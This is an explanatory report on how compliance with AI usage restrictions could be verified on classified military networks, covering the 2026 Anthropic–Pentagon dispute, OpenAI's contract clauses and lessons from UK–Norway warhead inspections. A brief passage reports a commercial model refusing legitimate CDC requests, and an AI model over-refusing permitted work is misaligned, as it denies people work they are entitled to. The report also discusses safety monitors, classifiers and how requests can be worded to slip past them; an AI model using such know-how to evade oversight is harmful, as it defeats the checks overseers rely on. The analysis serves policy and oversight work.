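# Verifying AI usage restrictions without seeing classified operations

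## Why a provider cannot see how its model is used on a classified network

Verifying AI usage restrictions on a classified network means checking that a government agency follows agreed limits on its use of an AI model without exposing the agency's secret work. AI companies sell language models to military and intelligence agencies, sometimes with conditions. For example, a company may forbid an agency to use its model for mass surveillance of the country's own citizens or to direct weapons without human control. The agency then runs the model on a classified network, which is cleared for secret information, closed to outsiders, and often not connected to the internet.

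The provider is the company that supplies the model and sets or agrees to the restrictions. The host is the agency whose network is being checked. The verifier is whoever checks compliance, and can be the provider itself, an official with a security clearance or an independent third party. On an ordinary commercial service, the provider can check compliance alone because customers' requests pass through systems it controls, but this is usually not the case on a classified network.

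The host needs to keep its operations secret. A prompt, the request a user gives the model, can name a target, a source or a gap in what the agency knows. Even the number of prompts can be sensitive, since a sudden rise in questions about one country may give away a coming operation. The provider's main secret is the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's permission. The provider also has reason to hide how its safeguards work. Many are safety classifiers, smaller models that flag requests and answers that seem to break a rule. A user who knows what sets off a classifier can word a request to get past it. Opening the host's logs and the provider's software to inspection would therefore expose secrets that each is unwilling to reveal.

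### Forms of deployment

How much a provider can see depends first on who runs the model, and where.

| Form of deployment | Who runs the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's service in a classified cloud | The provider, on servers cleared for secret data | Possibly requests, answers and flags, through cleared staff and within the contract | The model and its filters, as far as the host permits |
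| Model on a closed network | A contractor or cloud company working for the host | Nothing directly | Nothing after delivery, except by supplying a new version that the host accepts |
| Copy on a device in the field | The host's own personnel | Nothing | Nothing until someone reloads the device |

Every request in a classified cloud can pass through the provider's software, but the company as a whole may not be able to see the results. If the software flags a secret request, the flag is likely to be secret too, because it reveals something about the request. Only employees with the right clearance can read it, and they cannot freely share it with colleagues.

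The closed network is the form with the best public documentation because of a lawsuit between the US company Anthropic and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how Anthropic's model, Claude, reaches military users. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor and has no further role in deployment. It cannot view the prompts, or access, alter or shut down the model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, because it cannot patch the old one as a software company patches a program. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before they approve it.

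According to the order, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The host therefore holds some evidence about use, which matters for verification.

A provider can still influence how its model behaves on a classified network, because behaviour trained into the weights remains after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some legitimate requests. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Trained refusals can restrict use that the provider never sees, but they don't give it a record of what users requested or which requests the model fulfilled.

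When a copy of the model runs on a device such as a drone or a portable computer, even the host may have trouble keeping a central record, because the device can work without a connection. None of the four companies discussed below has publicly described such a deployment, and OpenAI has ruled it out under its agreement with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon contracts and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic was the first leading AI company on US classified networks. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* dates its support for American forces to June 2024. The company worked through third parties, including the data analytics firm Palantir and the cloud company Amazon Web Services, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov on partner platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company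 to support classified projects but did not let it see the prompts.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis for tools on the classified networks. In its complaint of March 2026, Anthropic described its model Claude as reportedly the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, on the Pentagon's classified systems.

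In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the demand came up in talks about GenAI.mil, a new platform for military staff. The Intercept instead reports that the two sides fell out in negotiations over classified networks. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

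On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on the ground that an adversary might sabotage those systems. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that, after the ban, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

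OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on February 28. On March 2 it published additional wording on domestic surveillance and said the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. xAI and Google also reached deals for classified networks. Google's agreement, which covers its Gemini models, became public in April. ClearanceJobs reported that it includes a sentence against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that it provides for adjustments to the model's safety settings and filters.

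How much Google can see is less clear. A Google spokesperson described the arrangement as access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the Pentagon deploys the model. Krell is an outside commentator, so his claim is weak evidence about the technical arrangements. But Google's statement does not contradict it, because a company can own servers without having the right to read what passes through them.

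Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that the work on Maven, a military data system from Palantir, had moved "months ago". A separate system, GenAI.mil, handles sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that models from OpenAI and xAI joined Google's there on August 31.

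### The court cases

The Pentagon had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge its actions in two courts. It won the first case. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and denied it a fair process, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

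The second case had the opposite result. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, heard argument on May 19, and upheld the designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". One of the three judges dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

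That request was the main open question in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. This forecast is based on few cases. Even a win for Anthropic would not let a provider check how its model is used, because the case is about the government's power to exclude a supplier.

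### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they can see

The dispute did produce two unusually direct statements about visibility, and at first sight they are hard to reconcile.

OpenAI made its statement on its website. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It then describes several layers of protection:

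- The model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI does not place it on devices in the field, where it could power an autonomous weapon.
- OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", the set of filters and other controls around the model, and decides what goes into it. It does not supply a version without safety training.
- Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".
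- The contract contains the restrictions, and OpenAI could terminate it if the government broke them.

On this basis, OpenAI wrote that the arrangement "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, "including running and updating classifiers".

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, filed a court declaration on March 20 in response to the charge that the company might interfere with Claude during a war. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* quotes him as writing that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log into a military system to modify or disable a model. Any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

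In an order, the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether, and if so how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic (2026) filed its opening brief on April 22. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company told the judges it has no access to Claude once the military has deployed it.

In the California case, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the same view of the facts, describing the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means and noting that the company cannot directly see military use. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

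Differences in deployment could explain most of the contrast. Anthropic delivered a model for others to run, while OpenAI says it runs the safety controls itself. That would place OpenAI's software between the user and the model for as long as the service operates. OpenAI made this comparison in its announcement, writing that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

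Claude Gov and OpenAI's deployment both have a monitor, so the comparison depends on who can read the monitor's output and whether it can stop a request. On Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block requests. OpenAI implies that it can see its monitor's output and that requests can be stopped, but its announcement does not explain how a flag gets from the classified network to a person at OpenAI, or what that person may do next.

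Both companies had an interest in what they said. OpenAI was defending a contract that many people had criticised, so it had reason to describe its control as strong. Anthropic was answering an accusation of possible sabotage, so it had reason to describe its control as weak. Anthropic's account nevertheless has better support, because the Pentagon controlled the network, had every reason to show that Anthropic could reach into it, and gave up the argument. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude around a military operation. He left that claim out of his second declaration a week later. Government lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and turned instead to the risk of a tampered update.

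OpenAI's statement has had no comparable test. It was also a promise about a system not yet in operation, whose architecture "will enable" verification. The most relevant document is a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract, which The Intercept obtained. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which is independent evidence for that layer. The government fully redacted a section called "System Oversight", so outside readers cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI a right to see flagged requests, limits such a right, or covers something else. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

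The public record on OpenAI therefore lacks several facts that a verifier would need: whether all military use of its models passes through its classifiers, whether the host can switch a classifier off or delay an update, and whether the cleared researchers read real requests or only help with engineering problems. Cloud-only deployment may keep the model out of a weapon that has to work without a connection, but a model in a data centre can still help to choose targets for people or machines elsewhere.

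Anthropic's statement, even if entirely accurate, covers what Anthropic could do and see, not whether the Pentagon kept to the two restrictions. Without "direct" visibility, the company could still learn about use by other routes. An Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular operation, so some information had evidently reached the company. The Pentagon later cited that question among its reasons for the supply chain designation, though Amodei had by then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Such informal contact is a poor substitute for a check because it depends on what partners mention and whether the provider is willing to risk asking.

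### A similar problem with nuclear warheads

Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a state promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead, an inspector must confirm that the warhead is real and that the state takes it apart, without learning how it is designed. Here the nuclear-armed state is the host and the inspector is the verifier. The secrecy is partly a legal obligation, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build such weapons. From 2007, the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, studied the problem together in the UK–Norway Initiative. They built equipment meant to give inspectors a simple answer without revealing the measurements behind it, and they rehearsed inspections with mock weapons. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegian staff playing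 the nuclear-armed host and British staff playing the inspectors.

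## Writing a restriction so that compliance can be checked

In the 2009 exercise, the host declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining bombs of one type and invited the inspectors to verify the process for one of them. The inspectors checked sealed containers with a detector that looked for one declared type of radioactive material. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) concluded afterwards that inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared. They noted, for example, that an instrument can test whether a container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium only if someone has stated that amount. The detector in the exercise had no such threshold, so a green light showed that the declared material was present but not whether there was enough of it for a bomb.

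The host has reasons to declare little, since an exact mass could help someone work out the design. A government agency has a similar difficulty with AI, because a list of the units that use a model, and on which networks, is sensitive in itself. But a verifier who has only a general promise has nothing to compare the records with. A usage restriction that someone can check needs:

- **A defined act.** "Surveillance" is a category. "Matching a location record to a named person" is an act that a verifier can look for in a log.
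- **A declared scope.** The text should list the networks, groups of users and model versions it covers. Otherwise the parties can disagree about whether it applies to a version that the agency has retrained on its own data.
- **An observable sign.** Something in a prompt, a log, a connection or a purchase record has to differ when a breach occurs.
- **A rule for unclear cases.** Someone must have the authority to decide them, by a deadline, and the parties must know what the user may do in the meantime. In the Norwegian exercise both teams thought a preparatory visit had settled most issues, then found that many details still needed agreement before monitoring could begin.

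### The published OpenAI wording

The contract extracts that OpenAI published in February and March 2026 can be tested against these requirements clause by clause.

The first clause allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". A breach would be an unlawful use, but a prompt rarely shows whether a use is lawful, because that depends on matters such as a court order, the user's authority or an agency lawyer's reading of a statute. The decisive evidence is therefore a legal opinion, which the agency holds and may classify. Two competent lawyers could also read the same log and disagree about whether the use was lawful. The clause also refers to "operational requirements" and to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but the extract does not identify them.

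On surveillance, the February version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. According to Axios' *Scoop*, because this wording covered only private information, it would have left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data from commercial brokers. The gap mattered in practice because the military buys such data in bulk, including Americans' personal information, without court oversight, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

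The March addition bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. To show a breach, a verifier would therefore have to prove the user's purpose, using the order that set the analyst's task, messages between the analyst and a supervisor, or a witness. The agency controls access to all of these. A log proving that an American's records passed through the model would not be enough. The qualifier is reasonable, because foreign intelligence work regularly picks up information about Americans by accident, and a ban without it would be broken almost at once. The sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". The published text leaves unclear whether this phrase limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, as the Pentagon could argue, or states that the ban agrees with the law, as OpenAI could argue.

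A second new sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that the limit covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal data. It does not forbid the military from giving the model purchased data for other purposes. Still, the clause on purchased data is the easiest part of the surveillance wording to check, because a purchase leaves an invoice and a file. The contracting office has the invoice, and the network's administrators can establish which files the model could read. A verifier could compare the two but would still have to show that the tracking was deliberate.

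The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Proving a breach requires showing that the model's output reached a weapon without a person approving the target, and that some rule required human control in that case. Engineers could establish the first from the system's connections and logs, which the military and its contractors hold. The second is a legal question, and if no rule required human control, the clause permits the use.

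### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, and even time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

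The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Autonomous weapons also need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries at each of two stages, before formal development and before fielding. Among other things, these officials verify that the weapon will keep to the time and area the commander intended and that lawyers have reviewed it.

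Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by engaging equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It also does not cover the CIA, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, because it applies only to the Department of Defense.

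The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Brennan Center adds that broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy the policy's standard of human judgment. OpenAI's clause depends on a requirement of "human control", but the Pentagon policy, which it most obviously refers to, requires human judgment and allows weapons that choose their own targets, so on a strict reading the clause may forbid very little.

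The Pentagon has described the directive as stricter than its text supports. An official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the absence of further operator intervention. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by contrast, suggests that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. This reading is doubtful, because the official later spoke of the directive as still in force. But a provider that relies on the clause would want the host to state in writing which interpretation applies.

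The directive is more useful to a verifier as a source of documents to check. Senior reviews produce approvals, and the directive calls for Pentagon acquisition rules that require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. A restriction could bar the model from sending data to any weapon system that has neither a senior approval nor a written exemption. A cleared verifier could then ask for the document instead of deciding how much human judgment is appropriate. This rule would not cover cases where a unit used a properly approved weapon badly, and the parties would have to decide whether a waiver counts as approval.

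The directive is also due to change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days and review it every year. OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. Unless another part of the contract specifies which version applies, the two sides could apply different editions of the directive to the same weapon.

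Legislation may not supply the missing definition. As NOTUS described it before any floor vote, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it too does not spell out what the phrase means.

### Signs of a breach and lawful uses that resemble one

For each restriction, a drafter can ask what evidence a breach would leave and what innocent activity would leave the same evidence. The table applies these questions to OpenAI's published terms and to an additional rule that bans connecting the model to fire control, the equipment that aims and fires a weapon.

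| Restriction | Observable sign | Lawful use that looks the same | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purposes only | A request for an act that needs special authority, with no authority on file | The same request under a valid but secret authority | The legal opinion, and whether a court would agree with it |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | Repeated requests about one American | Checking whether a foreign agent has approached that person | The user's purpose, and what happens to the answer afterwards |
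| No tracking of US persons with purchased data | A broker's file among the data the model can read | Searching the same file for a foreign target | Matching by another program before the data reaches the model |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Model output that reaches a weapon with no approval step | A simulation, or a weapon for which no rule requires human control | Whether an operator who approved a target considered it |
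| No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | An account or network address belonging to such an agency | Technical staff of the agency testing the network's security | Answers that another unit requests and passes on |
| Cloud deployment only | Model weights outside the agreed data centres | An authorised backup at another site | A field device that consults the cloud model over a link |
| No connection to fire control | A data path between the model and the fire-control computer | A maintenance program that reads fault codes | A person who copies the model's target list by hand |

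The restriction on intelligence agencies is among the easier ones to check because it concerns who the user is, but it does not appear in the new contract language that OpenAI quoted.

### One request with two possible targets

Suppose an analyst gives the model two files. One contains a year of phone locations from a data broker, with a number in place of each owner's name. The other lists addresses and the people who live there. The analyst asks the model to work out where each phone is at night and name its most likely owner.

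An analyst looking for a suspected arms dealer in a foreign port is doing ordinary intelligence work, but the March wording prohibits this kind of tracking when the target is a journalist who lives in Ohio. The instruction can be identical in both cases, and the model carries out the same steps, so a safety classifier given only the instruction could not tell them apart.

The clause protects US persons, which in surveillance law roughly means citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are. The coordinates help, but they can't establish a person's legal status. A phone that spends every night in Ohio is evidently in the United States, but its owner could be a foreign student, who may not be protected. A permanent resident is protected even on a business trip to Dubai. The record of a person's status is probably in an immigration database that neither the provider nor the model can access.

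The analyst might also ask about every phone in a foreign district, a few of which belong to visiting Americans, and learn their names without looking for them. This probably isn't a violation, because the restriction includes the word "intentionally." If the analyst asked an hour later for everywhere one of those Americans had been, that would be much harder to excuse. To notice the difference, a verifier needs to know who made each request and in what order, which a random sample of separate prompts might not show.

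A better restriction would have the agency declare the purpose in advance. For example:

- Before the model matches location records to names, the user enters the number of the order that authorised the search and marks the target as a US person, a foreign person or unknown.
- The agency treats "unknown" as a US person until a named official decides otherwise, within three days.
- The rule applies to every version of the model on a listed set of networks.

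A verifier could now search for matches that have no entry, without judging anyone's motives, and then compare a sample of entries with the orders they cite. Users could still make false entries, which would themselves be breaches. Comparing a false entry with the order might reveal it, but if the order were also false, the records would agree and the check would pass. The inspectors in Norway had the same problem when they asked for documents on the bomb's history. Norway and the United Kingdom judged that such documents have limited value unless inspectors can link them to measurements and other evidence.

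### Banning a purpose or banning a configuration

A ban on connecting the model to fire control restricts configuration, so an inspector doesn't have to determine why anyone uses the model. The inspector can examine the network diagram, the list of programs that may call the model, and the links into the fire-control computer. OpenAI's cloud-only term also restricts configuration, because it concerns where the weights are.

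OpenAI goes further and argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need the model on the device. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives reasons to doubt this. It distinguishes autonomy on the drone from autonomy in the software above it, which combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. CSIS expects the decision to strike to move into that upper layer, which need not be on the drone. It also says that most current drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. A weapon with such a link could in principle take its orders from a model in a data centre.

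According to CSIS, the directive's definition would cover targeting software if applied as written, but people still apply it to the drone or munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise sees no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract meant to cover targeting software should therefore name it.

A ban on connections also fails to cover people who transfer information between systems by hand. A model could rank 300 targets, and an officer could read the list and type the coordinates into another machine without breaking the rule. The Brennan Center cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran and rank them by importance. The ban would also stop harmless or even protective uses, such as a program that reads the aim point and warns of a nearby hospital. The host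 would ask for exceptions, and each one would raise the question of purpose again.

Another option is for the contract to require a step, such as having the system record a named operator's approval of each target before the data goes any further. The record would show who approved what, and how long after the recommendation. The timing matters because an operator under pressure may approve whatever appears on the screen. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Individual approval times would give a better idea, though an operator may not have spent the whole interval reviewing the target.

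Since June 2026 a provider has also had to consider what the government is likely to accept. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which personnel depend or "prevent use of" it, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A filter that blocks forbidden requests could violate this policy if the provider controls it, as OpenAI says it controls its own. The wording does not exclude software that only records requests for later review, and the memorandum lists the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes as part of the "controllability" it requires of every AI system the agencies adopt. Agencies are therefore more likely to accept restrictions that depend on records than restrictions that depend on blocking, although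 a record reveals a breach only after it has happened.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

All of this assumes that the verifier has the right text. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a contract document, P00003, that the Pentagon had released in a freedom of information lawsuit. The document listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of a version of P00003.

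OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document makes the denials harder to assess. The news outlet had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about this document, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one but gave no date.

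The two denials also differ in scope, since OpenAI's covers everything it ever agreed to and the Pentagon's covers only "active" contracts. The Pentagon's denial would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February before a later amendment replaced it. An innocent mix-up of drafts is quite possible, and both parties deny the clause, but they have not released the document that would prove their denials. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has a section under the same heading on Mission Models, and the government redacted its entire text.

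Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says it does not supply models without safety training. The phrase "minimal refusal" would not settle which description is right, because it includes no number and no list of requests on which to measure refusals. A verifier could test a term such as "refuses fewer than 2% of the requests in an agreed set".

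The surveillance amendment raised a similar question in March, when Axios reported that the parties had agreed on the new language but not yet signed it. Before any inspection, a verifier would need the signed contract with every amendment and its date, including the sections the public cannot read.

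## Letting inspectors into a secret site

A verifier who has the signed contract still needs evidence of what the host does, and most of that evidence is on the host's premises. Arms control specialists have a procedure for this called managed access, in which the host and the inspectors agree in advance where people without a security clearance may go, what they may see or measure, and how the host will protect everything else. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the agency responsible for US warheads, reports that British weapons staff drew on practice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention when they rehearsed managed access at their Burghfield warhead plant in 2002. The UK–Norway Initiative then tested it in exercises in December 2008, June 2009 and December 2010.

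### Torland and Luvania

Planners from Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a scenario around an invented treaty. Torland, a kingdom with nuclear weapons, had ten "Odin" bombs to dismantle and hosted inspectors from Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons. In the first two exercises, Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania, at a Norwegian nuclear site made to look like a weapons laboratory. Reversing the countries' real roles reduced the risk of leaking real secrets, because the Norwegian hosts had no warhead secrets to reveal. A cobalt-60 source, which emits gamma rays, replaced the plutonium in the mock bomb so that the instruments had something to detect.

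VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation that works on treaty verification, was an independent observer of the exercises. Its account, *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), points out that nobody practised evasion, although US teams had done so in a 1967 field test. The exercises therefore show whether two willing parties can make the rules work, but not how often inspectors would detect cheating.

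### The first visit, December 2008

The inspectors came to learn the layout of the site and to negotiate what they would be allowed to do when they returned. According to Reistad, Burjan and colleagues' *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009), Luvania arrived with a clear plan and put the onus on its host, Torland, which negotiated conservatively, referred questions to higher authority and agreed to things only "in principle".

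One refusal shows why the two sides had trouble judging each other's intentions. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container, to be sure the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the box. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors later admitted to Cliff and colleagues that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing. The request had a sound verification purpose but was also an attempt to learn more than the treaty required, so the hosts could not have judged it by its stated reason alone.

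The monitoring agreement the teams drafted left gaps. The planners filled some of them between the visits by circulating the minutes of an imaginary meeting, but many of the British players never read the minutes.

### The monitoring visit, June 2009

Each morning the two teams met in the Inspector Station, a room in a low-security part of the site. Here the inspectors could use their own computers, analyse photographs, write reports and argue with their hosts, with few restrictions. They then passed through a checkpoint into the high-security area, where Torland applied a much stricter set of controls:

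- Each inspector had sent a short CV in advance for a background check, and guards compared it with proof of identity at every crossing.
- Inspectors handed over phones and watches, and the hosts searched them with a metal detector. If one inspector failed to surrender a forbidden item, the hosts would cancel the visit for the whole team.
- Escorts and guards accompanied the inspectors. Shrouds covered sensitive objects, and markings on site showed which zones were closed to visitors.
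- The hosts supplied all the equipment used inside. Under the agreement, their staff would operate it while the inspectors watched.
- Inspectors could write only in numbered notepads with the hosts' pens. The hosts collected the pads at the exit and read the notes before releasing them.

Norway and the United Kingdom considered the Inspector Station very important, because the inspectors needed somewhere to think and work. But the hosts had to approve everything taken there from the secure area. The two countries expected that a real host would release handwritten notes or a photograph of a seal, but not computers or complex data files.

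The inspectors checked the sealed containers before and after each sensitive stage of disassembly but did not watch the stage itself. Their instrument showed only a red or green light. They also searched everything else that crossed the boundary of the work area. They reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked.

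Both conclusions were too favorable, given the evidence. The hosts did not have enough staff to escort the inspectors and also help them with their technical work. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some could take measurements with nobody watching, so the hosts could not be sure what had been recorded. Cliff and colleagues add that a misunderstanding led the inspectors to take all the measurements themselves, despite the agreement.

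The inspectors could not prove that the object was an Odin bomb, a difficulty known as the initialisation problem. Shrouds covered some of the dismantlement tools, and the inspectors could not seal those tools or rule out that a shroud hid smuggled material. Reviewers of the exercise also found several moments when the hosts could have diverted something.

The inspectors cited the hosts' "exemplary" cooperation as one reason for their confidence that the warhead had been dismantled, but a cheating host would have every reason to be just as helpful. Cliff and colleagues believe the hosts' openness contributed to the finding of high confidence, and they conclude that the inspectors could have only "some confidence" that the warhead had been dismantled.

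### Harmless answers that add up

Torland's team had to answer many small requests from individual inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom warned afterwards that answers that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. They suggested that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has collected all of them and can judge their combined effect.

An agency that opens its AI records would face the same risk. Suppose a verifier asks how many requests each office sent last month, which languages the documents were in, and at what hours the system was busiest. The agency might release any one of these answers, but someone with all three could learn that one office had started working through the night on documents in a single foreign language. Someone could also combine the answers with last quarter's, or with a newspaper story, so the agency would have to keep a list of everything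 it has released.

The host can also use the same argument as an excuse to refuse questions, because a verifier cannot test a claim that two harmless facts are dangerous together without seeing what they would reveal. Norway and the United Kingdom accepted that a host cannot always give full reasons for its security judgments. The practical solution is for the verifier to submit a complete list of questions before the first visit. The agency then assesses them once, as a set, and cannot claim to have found a new dangerous combination whenever a question becomes awkward.

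### A host that puts security first, December 2010

Norway's facilities were not high-security sites, and the planners thought the first two exercises had treated security too lightly. They held the third at a site belonging to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains British warheads. They used a low-security building there and asked the site's security staff to make it resemble a real weapons facility. The United Kingdom now played the host, Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to react to requests rather than offer help.

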